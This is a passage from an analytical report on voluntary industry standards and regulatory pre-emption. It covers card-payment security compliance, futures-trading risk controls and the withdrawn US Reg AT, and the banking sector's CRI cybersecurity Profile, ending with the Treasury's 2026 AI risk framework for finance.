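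The 86 per cent figure depends heavily on one fault. Some 63 per cent of the sites loaded scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had tampered with them. The researchers classed this as a must-fix weakness, but only one of their six scanners flagged it. More immediately dangerous faults were less common. Fourteen per cent of sites did not move visitors to an encrypted connection, 9 per cent ran an outdated remote-access program with known holes, and 5 per cent left a database port open to the internet.

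The figure could also be too low because the tool skipped 12 checks that might have disrupted the sites and looked for unsafe scripts only on the home page. The researchers reviewed its results for 100 randomly chosen sites and found one false alarm. They did not know which shops had passed a scan, but assumed that most had because banks demand it. A shop with a fault may have had a bad scanner, or a bank that never asked for the report. In either case, implementation was well below what one would expect from a compulsory standard.

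### What Verizon's figures measure

The longest data series on implementation comes from Verizon, the telecoms company, whose security business assesses firms against the PCI DSS. Its "full compliance" figures give the share of firms that had every required control in place at an interim assessment, some months before the annual one, rather than the share that passed the annual assessment. Nearly all the firms had passed a previous assessment, so the figures show how many had kept their controls working between inspections.

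| Year | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In Verizon's 2015 report, 80 per cent of firms failed the interim compliance assessment, down from 88.9 and 92.5 per cent in the previous two reports, according to Digital Transactions.

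The two columns show that the share of firms with every control in place halved between 2019 and 2023, while the average share of missing controls fell from 7.7 to 4.5 per cent. A firm fails if it misses even one control. A gap of 4.5 per cent is about 11 of the 252 detailed requirements, so the typical firm in 2023 met most of the standard but not all of it. Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* therefore overstated the problem in its title. The 27.9 per cent it reported measured complete compliance, and a firm can miss a document check without exposing any card data.

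The weakest area was regular security testing, which only 47.6 per cent of firms had fully in place in 2023. One firm in five could not show that it had run the four external scans required over the previous year. Some firms were therefore missing even the imperfect kind of scan that Rahaman and colleagues tested.

Verizon attributes part of the fall in 2023 to the work of moving to a new version of the standard, and part of the earlier decline to the pandemic, which reduced the number of assessments. The small samples are also a reason for caution. In 2018 Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. But the published percentages fit a sample of 63 organisations in 2023, nine of them fully compliant, and 34 in 2022, 11 of them fully compliant. One more or one fewer compliant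 organisation would change the result by about 1.6 percentage points in 2023 and 3 in 2022.

The firms are not typical of merchants either. Verizon takes its data from full assessment reports by itself and five other assessor companies, which leaves out the small shops that only fill in a questionnaire. It says that it cannot claim the results are representative and does not know what share of the world's assessments they cover. Verizon also sells compliance assessments. *Beyond PCI*, by Breat, a Verizon manager, reported that the company's consultants had completed 20,000 of them since 2012. A low compliance rate is good advertising for that business, although nothing suggests that Verizon altered the figures, and the other five companies contribute to them.

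### Were the breached firms really compliant?

When a certified company loses card data, defenders of the standard argue that the fault lies with the company rather than the standard, because investigators usually find that the company was not compliant at the time. Some evidence supports this. According to eWeek, Verizon's 2018 report found that only 8.4 per cent of organisations with a confirmed card breach met the requirement to log and monitor access when the breach happened. In Verizon's ordinary assessments in 2023, 60.3 per cent of firms met it.

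That is a large difference, and poor monitoring may well make breaches more likely or more damaging. But the two groups did not get the same inspection. After a breach, investigators know that something went wrong and look until they find it, and a thief going unnoticed for months is itself a sign of inadequate monitoring. Verizon's interim figures show that most firms would fail a strict inspection on some point, whether or not anyone had attacked them, so a fault found after a breach did not necessarily cause it.

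Visa may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or at the time of the breach. The merchant and its bank therefore have a financial interest in showing that the merchant complied, while the card brands have an interest in defending the standard.

The US retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 through insecure practices on its internal networks, although it officially counted as compliant with the PCI DSS at the time. Either the standard was not enough to protect Target, or the certification system failed because Target's compliant status was wrong or out of date, leaving the bank and customers who relied on that status with little protection. Verizon made a similar point in 2015, when it said that passing an assessment proves compliance only at that moment and only for the sites and systems checked.

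Verizon's compliance series and Rahaman and colleagues both measure how well firms implement the controls. Neither compares breach rates at firms with and without them, so the effect on outcomes remains uncertain. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals compromised 60 million US payment cards in 2018, fourteen years after the first version of the standard, but nobody knows how many they would have compromised without it.

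### Version 4 and its deadline

The Council released version 4.0 in March 2022 and retired the previous version two years later. Some of the new requirements became compulsory only on 31 March 2025. The document grew from 139 to 360 pages, mostly through added guidance. It requires more evidence that controls keep working between assessments, which is where the interim figures were weakest. It also lets a firm design its own control if it can show that the control meets the objective. This gives capable firms more freedom but makes the assessor's judgement matter more.

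Merchants must now keep a list of the scripts that run on their payment pages, authorise each one and check them for tampering. Criminals had been inserting code into these scripts to copy card details as customers typed them, and in 2018 they took data from 380,000 transactions at one airline this way. The new rules address the must-fix fault that Rahaman and colleagues found most often in their survey six years earlier, on 63 per cent of sites.

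Enforcement again met resistance. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council updated some of its compliance tools in response to complaints and suggestions from members and others. It also set up a task force on how online shops could meet the newest requirements, and during the year it revised one of the self-assessment questionnaires. These changes may have been sensible, since a rule that small shops cannot follow does not protect their customers. They also show that merchants can still influence a compulsory standard after it is published. Verizon's latest figures stop at 2023 and do not show whether version 4 has improved compliance.

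The Council also published advice in 2025 on using AI in assessments and on deploying AI systems where firms handle payments. This advice is voluntary and will probably remain so unless the card networks require firms to follow it.

### What happened to the law

Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that US federal law did not require compliance with the PCI DSS, though laws in Nevada, Minnesota and Washington referred to it. They found no legal penalty specifically for cheating in the certification process, and thought that a merchant who gave false answers on the questionnaire would probably face no direct legal consequences. The merchant would more likely be penalized later, through the card networks, if a breach exposed the false answers.

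A state law can still preserve a duty that the card networks have dropped. Mastercard's 2025 exemption does not apply where a law requires the merchant to comply with the standard and prove it. A law that adopts whichever version of the standard is current also gives the Council some power over legal duties, because a new edition changes what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

It is much less clear whether the standard eased pressure for a federal law. It could have, since legislators had less reason to write rules for card data once the card networks enforced their own. The Council reported more than 30 public policy meetings in 2025, but these show only that it explains its work to governments. Rahaman and colleagues mention no federal bill that its sponsors dropped because of the standard, although they were not looking for one. The standard also covers only payment cards,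 so it could have replaced only part of a general law on data security.

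## Automated trading controls and the US rule that was withdrawn

Visa and Mastercard could write their security standard into contracts, but the Futures Industry Association (FIA) has no comparable power. Its members include trading firms and the brokers that clear their trades, and its advice on automated trading has been voluntary since it first appeared in 2010. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date, and by 2020 electronic systems handled 96 per cent of futures trading on US exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US, spent seven years considering whether to make controls like FIA's compulsory. It proposed a rule and then withdrew it, which may be an example of pre-emption, in which a voluntary measure prevents a stricter public rule.

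### Controls against runaway orders

On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices fell more than 5 per cent in minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. An automated order to sell stock-index futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange set off the fall, known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, concluded that such an order can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program does not take price into account.

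That November, FIA published recommendations on risk controls for trading firms. It added advice on changing software safely and on how brokers should handle orders in March 2012, and published a guide to building and running automated trading systems in March 2015. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) consolidates this work and extends it to trading systems that use AI. Four of the controls it describes were central to the argument over regulation.

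| Control | What it does | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | Rejects any order above a set quantity | Trading firm, broker and exchange |
| Price collar | Holds or rejects orders priced too far from a reference price, such as the last trade | Exchange |
| Message throttle | Warns or blocks a firm that sends too many messages per second | Exchange, with optional limits at the firm or broker |
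| Kill switch | Stops a participant's trading at once and usually cancels its open orders | Trading firm, broker or exchange |

The controls overlap on purpose. If a trader means to sell 100 contracts but types 10,000, the firm's own limit should stop the order. If somebody has switched that limit off, the broker's or the exchange's limit may still catch it. The kill switch is a last resort if these checks fail. FIA recommends that a trading firm be unable to override a kill switch that its broker has activated. A throttle should never block a cancellation, because a firm whose program has gone wrong needs to withdraw its orders quickly.

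The guidance sets no figures for maximum order size or message rate. Each firm or exchange chooses its own, since a sensible limit for a heavily traded contract would be far too high for one that hardly trades. An auditor could easily check that a firm has an order limit, but would find it much harder to judge whether the limit is low enough to stop a damaging order. A firm with a very generous limit would still be following most of the advice.

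### The regulator asks what firms already do

In September 2013 the CFTC published its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, a long list of questions about throttles, collars, order limits, trading pauses, software testing and the possible registration of firms that trade automatically. The CFTC drew the list partly from its own advisory committee and from international and European regulators, and partly from FIA's working groups, whose advice thus became a source for a possible rule.

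The CFTC asked firms which controls they already used, how well they worked and what they cost. It also asked whether it needed to act to make the controls more uniform. Only the industry could answer most of these questions.

Some controls were already compulsory. In April 2012 the CFTC required clearing firms, the brokers that guarantee their customers' trades, to set risk limits and screen automated orders against those limits by computer. In June 2012 it required exchanges to maintain controls against price distortions and market disruptions. Firms that traded only their own money had much more freedom, and a new rule would mainly affect them.

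### What the surveys can support

FIA replied to the CFTC in December 2013 with a submission that drew on nearly 100 people from its member firms. To support the reply, it had run two surveys of its members, one answered by 26 trading firms and the other by nine clearing firms. Its own magazine, Futures Industry (2014), reported the results.

All 26 trading firms said they used some form of order-size limit, checks on incoming market data, limits on repeated automatic trades, and controls against trading with themselves. All nine clearing firms reported throttles, price collars, order-size limits and some means of stopping orders in an emergency.

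These figures measure uptake, and the questions were easy to answer favourably. A firm could report "some form of" a control whether its limit was well chosen or nominal. Clearing firms could count controls that the exchange ran for them, so their answers partly describe the exchanges' controls. For drop copy, a live report from the exchange that lets a firm check its own trading records, the survey grouped firms that used it with firms that were only considering it. Nobody inspected the systems, and the members knew that their association was about to use the results in an argument about regulation.

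The samples were also small. Even if the 26 trading firms were a random draw from the whole industry and all answered accurately, a unanimous result would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with about 11 per cent of trading firms lacking a given control. For nine clearing firms the figure is 28 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the respondents were FIA members who chose to reply.

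FIA ran similar surveys in 2010, 2015 and 2018, and summarised all four in a presentation to the CFTC's technology committee on 3 October 2019 (FIA, 2019). It reported a substantial increase in price bands and trading halts since 2010 and a "steady upward trend" in basic controls such as order-size limits. The presentation gave neither percentages nor the number of firms that had answered. It also described kill switches and some other tools as "widely available", which does not show how many firms had turned them on.

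The trend in order limits is difficult to reconcile with the 2013 results. If every trading firm and clearing firm that replied in 2013 already had such limits, the share could not have risen further. The increase must have come before 2013, at the exchanges, or from firms that had not answered before, unless it reflects better limits at firms that already had some. The survey summary does not show which explanation is correct.

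The trend also does not show what caused the increase. Binding rules introduced in 2012, midway through the period, covered clearing firms and exchanges, so some of their progress was compliance with the law. Trading firms offer a fairer test of voluntary guidance, but they had their own reasons to adopt controls, since a faulty program could bankrupt them. The surveys are reasonable evidence that FIA's more engaged members regarded these controls as normal by 2013, but they do not show how many firms had working controls or whether firms adopted them because of FIA's advice.

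There is even less evidence on outcomes. In September and October 2019, the number of messages in Eurodollar futures, a contract on US dollar interest rates, rose sharply, and the press reported a tenfold rise in data volume. The exchange responded by increasing its penalties for excessive messaging and cutting off repeat offenders. FIA gave its upbeat presentation during this surge. The episode shows that a market could still be flooded with messages when brokers reported using throttles, although one episode cannot show that the controls were failing generally.

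### A rule with a source-code clause

The CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Reg AT, in December 2015. The proposal would have required risk controls at certain automated trading firms, at their brokers and at exchanges. Some trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC for the first time, even though they held no customers' money.

The most contentious clause would have required firms to preserve their source code, the written instructions that make up a trading program, and give it to the CFTC on request. The CFTC would not have needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court. A firm's code can reveal its whole trading strategy, so a leak could destroy the value of the business. Quick access to the code might have helped the CFTC find out why a program had gone wrong.

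The CFTC received 54 comment letters. Many opposed registration, the source-code clause, the three layers of controls and what they saw as a single set of rules for very different firms. After a public discussion in June 2016 it received 19 more letters, all of which expressed concern. In November 2016 it published a revised version that cut the layers of controls from three to two and changed the registration and source-code provisions. It then received another 27 letters. Commenters still thought the rules too detailed, feared duplicate controls, and argued that the costs exceeded the benefits.

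Two groups that campaign for stricter financial regulation, Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets, wanted a firmer rule and had argued that the 2015 version left firms too much discretion. The CFTC had called that version "principles-based", a term that FIA and later commissioners also used for the lighter approach they preferred. The shared term therefore did little to settle the two sides' disagreement about how much detail a rule needs.

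### Withdrawal by three votes to two

The CFTC took no further step on the proposal until June 2020, when it voted three to two to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects the policies of registering firms because of how they trade, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing particular risk controls.

The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Reg AT rested on a mistaken assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also objected that its list of controls would have locked in 2015 practices, even though futures volumes had since grown by more than 50 per cent. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the source-code clause "likely unconstitutional". He cited FIA's surveys as evidence of widespread adoption and said exchanges and firms had their own reasons to manage these risks.

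The dissenters accepted that the proposal had faults. Dan Berkovitz thought some of it may have been "a bridge too far", but disagreed that it had no value. Rostin Behnam wrote that market displeasure with a few ideas was "not a reason to throw away the rest of the proposal". He also found it very unusual to hold a separate vote to withdraw a proposal that an earlier commission had issued unanimously.

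On the same day, the commissioners voted four to one to propose three Electronic Trading Risk Principles. They adopted the final version that December. The principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to run risk controls on every electronic order before it trades, and to tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption. An exchange's rules and controls satisfy the principles if they are "reasonably designed", which the CFTC judges by an objective standard.

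The principles bind exchanges directly and reach trading firms only through the exchanges' rules, much as card networks' rules reach shops through their banks. Exchanges are well placed to apply controls because every order must pass through them, whether or not the firm that sent it belongs to FIA.

Supporters and opponents largely agreed that the principles would change little at first. Quintenz believed all exchanges already had such controls and said the proposal "merely codifies the existing market practice". Behnam saw this as a weakness and wondered whether the commission was doing more than "creating a box to check". Reg AT had more than six pages of rule text, while the principles were three sentences long. Behnam also worried that the vague wording could let a later commission punish an exchange for something nobody had told it to do. Berkovitz pointed out that exchanges had had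 a general duty to control disruptions since 2012, and said the CFTC's wish to clarify it suggested that broad principles had not been enough.

FIA's influence on the replacement is easier to trace than its influence on the withdrawal. In its 2019 presentation, FIA had recommended that all electronic orders pass through risk controls at the exchange, which is almost exactly what the second risk principle requires. According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), CFTC staff referred to that presentation and to the surveys when they introduced the new principles. The guidance hardened only mildly, because it became part of a duty that exchanges could mostly meet by carrying on as before.

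### When it pays to head off a rule

Firms have openly used voluntary controls to avoid regulation before. In 1995 the Wall Street Journal reported that six large securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on privately traded derivatives in order to prevent legal restrictions.

Suppose a new rule would cost an industry 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. If the industry does nothing, its expected cost is 60. It could instead adopt a programme that would persuade some of the rule's supporters that they no longer need it. A strong programme would persuade more of them than a modest one.

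| Industry's choice | Cost of the programme | Chance of the rule | Expected cost of the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Modest programme | 15 | 30% | 30 | 45 |
| Strong programme | 40 | 10% | 10 | 50 |

The industry chooses the modest programme because the strong one would cost another 25 and save only another 20. Suppose instead that the chance of a rule starts at 20 per cent and the modest programme cuts it to 10 per cent. The industry then does nothing, because the expected cost of doing nothing is 20, while the modest programme brings the total to 25 (15 for the programme and 10 for the remaining chance of a rule). A programme pays only if it reduces the expected cost of the rule by more than the programme costs. This calculation does not depend on how much harm the programme prevents.

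Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that the Journal of Law and Economics published in 2000, explain where such chances come from. Their model, which concerns pollution, has three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on it.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. Organising costs them money and time. If they go ahead, the firms lobby against them and the government settles on a rule.
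3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever requirements now apply.

Firms can pre-empt the political fight by doing just enough in the first stage to make organising not worthwhile for consumers. If organising is very expensive, consumers would stay out anyway, so firms do nothing. If it is very cheap, firms would have to do so much to keep consumers satisfied that they may prefer to fight. Firms pre-empt at costs in between, and over a wider range of costs if they can coordinate, which a trade association can help them do.

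Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice. US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them at the time. States with more members of conservation groups per head had lower releases, as one would expect if firms there faced a greater threat of regulation. The researchers used a statistical method that allows for the possibility that polluted states attract more campaigners. Their measure is still indirect, and a state with many conservationists may differ in other ways that also make its factories cleaner.

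Their most surprising result is that pre-emption can leave both firms and consumers better off. Consumers accept a weaker measure than they might have won, but they avoid the cost of fighting for a stronger one, and they would have fought if that had left them better off. This argument requires that consumers can see accurately what firms are doing and that firms cannot abandon the measure later. Trade association guidance often meets neither condition. A legislator who relies on a survey in which firms describe their own controls may accept a programme that is weaker than it looks, and a firm can drop a voluntary control without telling anyone.

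The chance of regulation also does not affect voluntary effort in a simple way. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, assume that a bill may fail even after a campaign group proposes it. Suppose the bill would require an industry to cut pollution by 50 units. The cost of a cut is the square of its size, so 50 units cost 2,500. The campaign group values each unit cut at 1 and must spend 5 to get the bill proposed.

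- If the bill has a 15 per cent chance, a voluntary cut of about 17 units is enough to make a campaign pointless. It costs about 280, less than the expected 375 from the bill, so the industry makes the cut.
- At 50 per cent the industry would need to cut 40 units, at a cost of 1,600. The bill's expected cost is only 1,250, so the industry takes its chances.
- At 90 per cent a cut of just over 44 units costs about 1,980, against an expected 2,250, and the industry volunteers again.

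If the chance were below 10 per cent, the group would never campaign and the industry would not have to do anything. At least in this model, then, it is too simple to advise governments that a stronger threat always produces more self-regulation. The model may also help explain why some industries volunteer when regulation seems a long way off.

### Was this pre-emption?

The sequence of events broadly fits pre-emption. An industry adopted voluntary controls, its association measured their uptake, a commissioner cited the measurements, and the CFTC withdrew a stricter rule. But FIA's guidance did not stop the CFTC from unanimously proposing that rule five years after the guidance was published. The guidance may have made a rule easier to write, because it supplied some of the ideas in the 2013 questions.

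A change of commissioners is the strongest alternative explanation. All five people who voted in 2020 had joined the commission since the original proposal. The three Republicans voted to withdraw the proposal and the two Democrats voted against withdrawal. The majority objected on principle to detailed controls and to registering firms that held no customers' money, and would probably have opposed the rule even if FIA had never run a survey.

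The source-code clause also hurt the proposal by giving the industry a simple objection about property and privacy that did not require defending weak controls. But the clause cannot explain the whole outcome, because the CFTC could have dropped it and kept the order limits. Instead, the agency expressly rejected prescriptive controls as well.

Cost is a less convincing explanation than it first appears, because a rule requiring controls that nearly all firms already had should have been cheap. FIA argued both that adoption was widespread and that the rule would be burdensome. Both can be true if the expense came from registration, keeping source code, duplicate checks or rebuilding a working system to match the rule's wording. That would have been a reason to remove the parts of the rule that caused the expense.

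The guidance probably influenced what replaced Reg AT more than it influenced the decision to withdraw the rule. It gave the commission's majority a respectable argument that markets would still be protected, and it offered an existing alternative to the rule. A commission that wanted a strict rule could have cited the same surveys as evidence that firms could easily comply.

Exchanges and trading firms had a great deal at stake and employed people who understood the proposed rule in detail, while the public had little reason to write to the CFTC about message throttles. The model predicts that when the public finds it this hard to organise, firms need to volunteer very little to avoid a rule. Firms adopted controls anyway, which suggests that fear of losing their own money mattered at least as much as fear of regulation.

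### Does self-regulation change people's minds?

Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary action makes people less willing to press for a rule. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers asked people how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary scheme and asked again (Malhotra, 2019).

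Companies in the schemes promised packaging with either 70 or 30 per cent recycled content, and either all or only half of the industry's companies took part. All three groups became less keen on strict regulation when they heard about fairly modest schemes. The number of companies taking part mattered more than what they promised.

The researchers used the answers to simulate how often supporters of regulation would outweigh opponents. Supporters did so in 68 per cent of simulations with no voluntary scheme, 16 per cent when every company joined an undemanding scheme, and 4 per cent when every company joined a demanding one. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit from an undemanding scheme if every company joined. The researchers' 2017 working paper reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part, while the published article says that it was strongest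 when all of them did.

Given this finding, a survey in which every respondent reports "some form of" a control is especially useful to an industry, because it suggests complete participation and leaves the depth of the controls vague. Malhotra suggests that stock-market circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, may pre-empt a tax or a ban on high-frequency trading, but he offers this as an illustration and does not test it.

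Later studies give reason to doubt how large the effect is. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and found no significant change in support for a bottle deposit law. In the other, they described Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees, where they expected opinions to shift more easily. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or about 5 when they compared each person's answers before and after.

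Kim and colleagues found signs of two effects that partly cancelled out. People who heard about Walmart's programme were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which reduced their support for a law, but less likely to expect Walmart to oppose one, which increased that support. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, likewise found that an announcement by companies can increase support for legislation, and that the effects depend on a person's politics.

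The Walmart and Coca-Cola results concern single companies, so they do not directly contradict a finding about whole industries. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which an entire industry joins. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. The original result for voters now looks fragile, or at least dependent on how researchers present the choice.

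The repeat study did not cover officials, who matter most for a technical rule on futures trading. Few voters have any opinion on Reg AT. Five commissioners and their staff decided what to do with the rule after reading letters mainly from people in the industry, and an opinion poll cannot measure how an industry's record affects a meeting with regulators. The experiments are therefore better evidence about pre-emption on well-known public issues than about this case.

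### Where the rules were binding

The collapse of the US proposal left it unclear whether a binding rule would have worked better. In August 2012 a coding error in the trading software of Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, sent a large number of mistaken orders to the New York Stock Exchange, causing price swings in nearly 150 shares. Early reports put Knight's loss at about $440 million, while Behnam's dissent puts it at more than $460 million.

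FIA's first recommendations were almost two years old by then, and it had published its advice on software changes five months earlier. Knight was also subject to a compulsory rule, the SEC's Market Access Rule, which already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have risk controls. In October 2013 the SEC charged Knight with violating it. The rule had not ensured that Knight's controls were adequate, just as a compulsory card standard did not ensure that shops met every requirement.

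Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, less than 3 per cent of what the error cost it. For a firm trading with its own money, the loss was a far heavier punishment than the settlement. The case is poor evidence against regulation in general, since nobody can count the firms that avoided a similar loss because the rule made them install a limit. It is also weak evidence for Reg AT, which would have covered futures, not the shares Knight was trading.

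Unlike the CFTC, the EU made controls on automated trading binding. Its securities regulator issued guidelines in December 2011, and a law known as MiFID II has applied since January 2018. The law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls and to notify their regulators. High-frequency traders need authorisation even if they trade only for themselves. Detailed rules under the law require price collars, maximum order sizes, message limits and a kill function. Regulators can ask a firm to describe its strategies and limits, so they can learn a good deal without routinely collecting its source code.

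A later economic model, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), is consistent with this contrast, since it allows for more self-regulation in the US and more public regulation in Europe. The difference in law would make a useful but imperfect experiment if somebody counted trading disruptions the same way in both places. A firm that trades in both markets has to build the European controls anyway and may well use them in the US, which could explain some of the adoption that FIA reported in 2018.

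In its 2024 guidance, FIA still urges caution about making message throttles compulsory, because no single setting would suit every strategy and contract. This is a good argument against a universal numerical limit, but it is less persuasive against the European approach, which requires each firm to have a limit and lets the firm choose the number.

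## Bank cybersecurity and AI: guidance that supervisors accept without endorsing

In 2018 FIA also backed a cybersecurity questionnaire that a bank could show to any of its supervisors. The joint press release on the website of GFMA, a global trade body for capital markets, lists press contacts at six associations, including FIA, the American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The questionnaire later became the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) Profile. No card network backs it, and no federal bank regulator requires it. Its influence depends on supervisors who can inspect a bank's records, return to check on progress and order changes.

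### One questionnaire for many supervisors

Nine federal regulators oversee parts of the US financial sector, and state agencies add their own rules. Josh Magri, then at the Bank Policy Institute, told the ABA's magazine that nobody had standardised how these regulators talked about cybersecurity or issued guidance on it (Knudson, 2018). Several supervisors could therefore ask the same bank much the same question in different ways.

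The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body that works to protect financial infrastructure, spent two years on a common version, with a working group that included global and community banks. According to *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the group started from the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), international guidance for financial market infrastructure, and the US bank regulators' own assessment tool. It also matched the questions to the controls in ISO 27001. The council hoped to cut banks' work on cybersecurity compliance by 49 to 73 per cent, depending on their size.

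In May 2020 a coalition of 31 financial institutions and trade associations, led by the Bank Policy Institute, created CRI to maintain the Profile (ABA Banking Journal, *New Industry Coalition to Support Banks’ Cyber Risk, Compliance Efforts*, 2020). FS-ISAC's *The CRI Profile* describes CRI's founder, Magri, as the Profile's principal architect at the Bank Policy Institute, where he also oversaw regulatory advocacy. The Profile's sponsors advertised it as a way to save time on compliance rather than to prevent breaches.

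The Profile links each statement about a bank's controls to passages on the same subject in official texts. For example, several of these texts cover checking the identity of people who log in.

| Text | What it asks of a bank | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Authenticate users, services and hardware | Voluntary |
| ISO 27001 | Use secure login methods | Voluntary |
| Federal interagency security guidelines | Consider controls that authenticate users and admit only authorised people, and adopt those that suit the bank | Binding, despite the name |
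| New York's cybersecurity regulation | Require a second proof of identity, with limited exceptions | Binding on firms that the state's financial regulator supervises |

Suppose one statement in the questionnaire covers login checks. The bank answers it once, attaches its records, and can show the same answer to a federal examiner and to New York's regulator. This saves work only where the federal and New York texts agree, so the bank still has to read the texts that the mapping identifies. For example, a bank might be able to defend using only passwords for a low-risk system under the federal guidelines, yet still break the New York rule.

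### The regulators retire their own tool

The regulators also had a questionnaire, the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal bank regulators and the states coordinate their examinations, released it in June 2015. Banks could use it voluntarily to identify their risks and judge how well prepared they were.

By early September 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Sunset of FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2024) had told the banks the agency supervises that regulators would retire the tool. They took it off the FFIEC website on 31 August 2025. In its *CAT Sunset Statement*, the FFIEC called the tool's basic controls sound but declined to update it to reflect newer government resources. It referred banks directly to those resources, which were NIST's revised framework and the Cybersecurity and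 Infrastructure Security Agency's performance goals. It also named two industry tools that banks could consider, the CRI Profile and the Center for Internet Security's controls.

The FFIEC added that it did not endorse any particular tool. The Federal Reserve took the same position while letting CRI present its tool. *Say Goodbye to the CAT* (Merriam, 2025), a notice to banks in the Richmond Fed's district, lists the "Ask the Fed" sessions at which outside bodies presented their tools, including CRI's in April 2025, and repeats that the Fed endorses no specific self-assessment tool. On 13 August, less than three weeks before the old tool was retired, the FFIEC held a webinar on the CRI Profile. The event page, *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition* (FFIEC, 2025), includes a disclaimer that the speakers' views do not bind the council.

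### Why a mention is a strong push

US bank examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from supervisory guidance, so they can hardly criticise one for ignoring a trade body's questionnaire. But they test every bank against the binding security guidelines, and a bank has to show them that it has assessed its risks. The FFIEC also told banks to ensure that any tool they chose supported effective controls and suited their level of risk, so a bank has to be ready to defend its choice.

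A tool that regulators have named is easier to defend. A security officer at a small bank might choose between the CRI Profile and a questionnaire from an unknown software vendor, and both might be adequate. If an examiner asks about the choice, the officer would have to justify the questionnaire, but the Profile needs much less explaining because the examiner's own agency has presented it to banks. In this way, sector guidance can become close to a requirement even though no one has ordered banks to use it.

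The push has limits, since banks had at least four named options, two of them from the government, and credit unions could keep using their own regulator's version of the old tool. The Profile also does not offer the protection that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives to firms following guidance it has confirmed. The FFIEC said that these tools are not examination programmes and that examiners may look at areas the tools leave out, so a bank could complete the whole Profile and still be criticised.

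New York's financial regulator went a little further. It recognised the Profile as an assessment framework, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Cyber Risk Institute Updates Cybersecurity Profile*. That gave the Profile formal standing with one supervisor, but recognising it as a way to assess risk is different from accepting a completed Profile as proof of compliance.

The closest thing to an uptake figure comes from 2020, when ABA Banking Journal wrote that "many institutions" were implementing the Profile and that the regulatory community accepted it. The ABA had helped write the Profile, and "accepted" was more favourable than the wording federal regulators later used. Neither CRI nor the regulators appear to have published the share of banks that use the Profile, the share that have implemented its controls, or any comparison of breaches at users and non-users. The regulators examine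 every bank, so they could collect both shares more easily than anyone else. The saving of 49 to 73 per cent was a forecast, and no follow-up seems to have tested it.

### The same method applied to AI

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a glossary of AI terms. The framework adapts NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to financial firms. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes both documents as practical tools for carrying out the President's AI Action Plan.

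The industry did much of the writing. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* explains that a public-private group developed the documents and credited CRI as a co-author of the framework. The private side was the FSSCC, which has more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard. The public side was a committee of 18 federal and state regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, chaired by a Treasury official. The group, quoted in Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, calls the framework "industry-led" and says that more than 100 financial institutions collaborated on it.

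The Treasury's role was to convene, publish and promote. It officially launched the document but gave it no legal force, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the Treasury as preferring "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". The regulators on the committee did not issue the framework as their own supervisory guidance.

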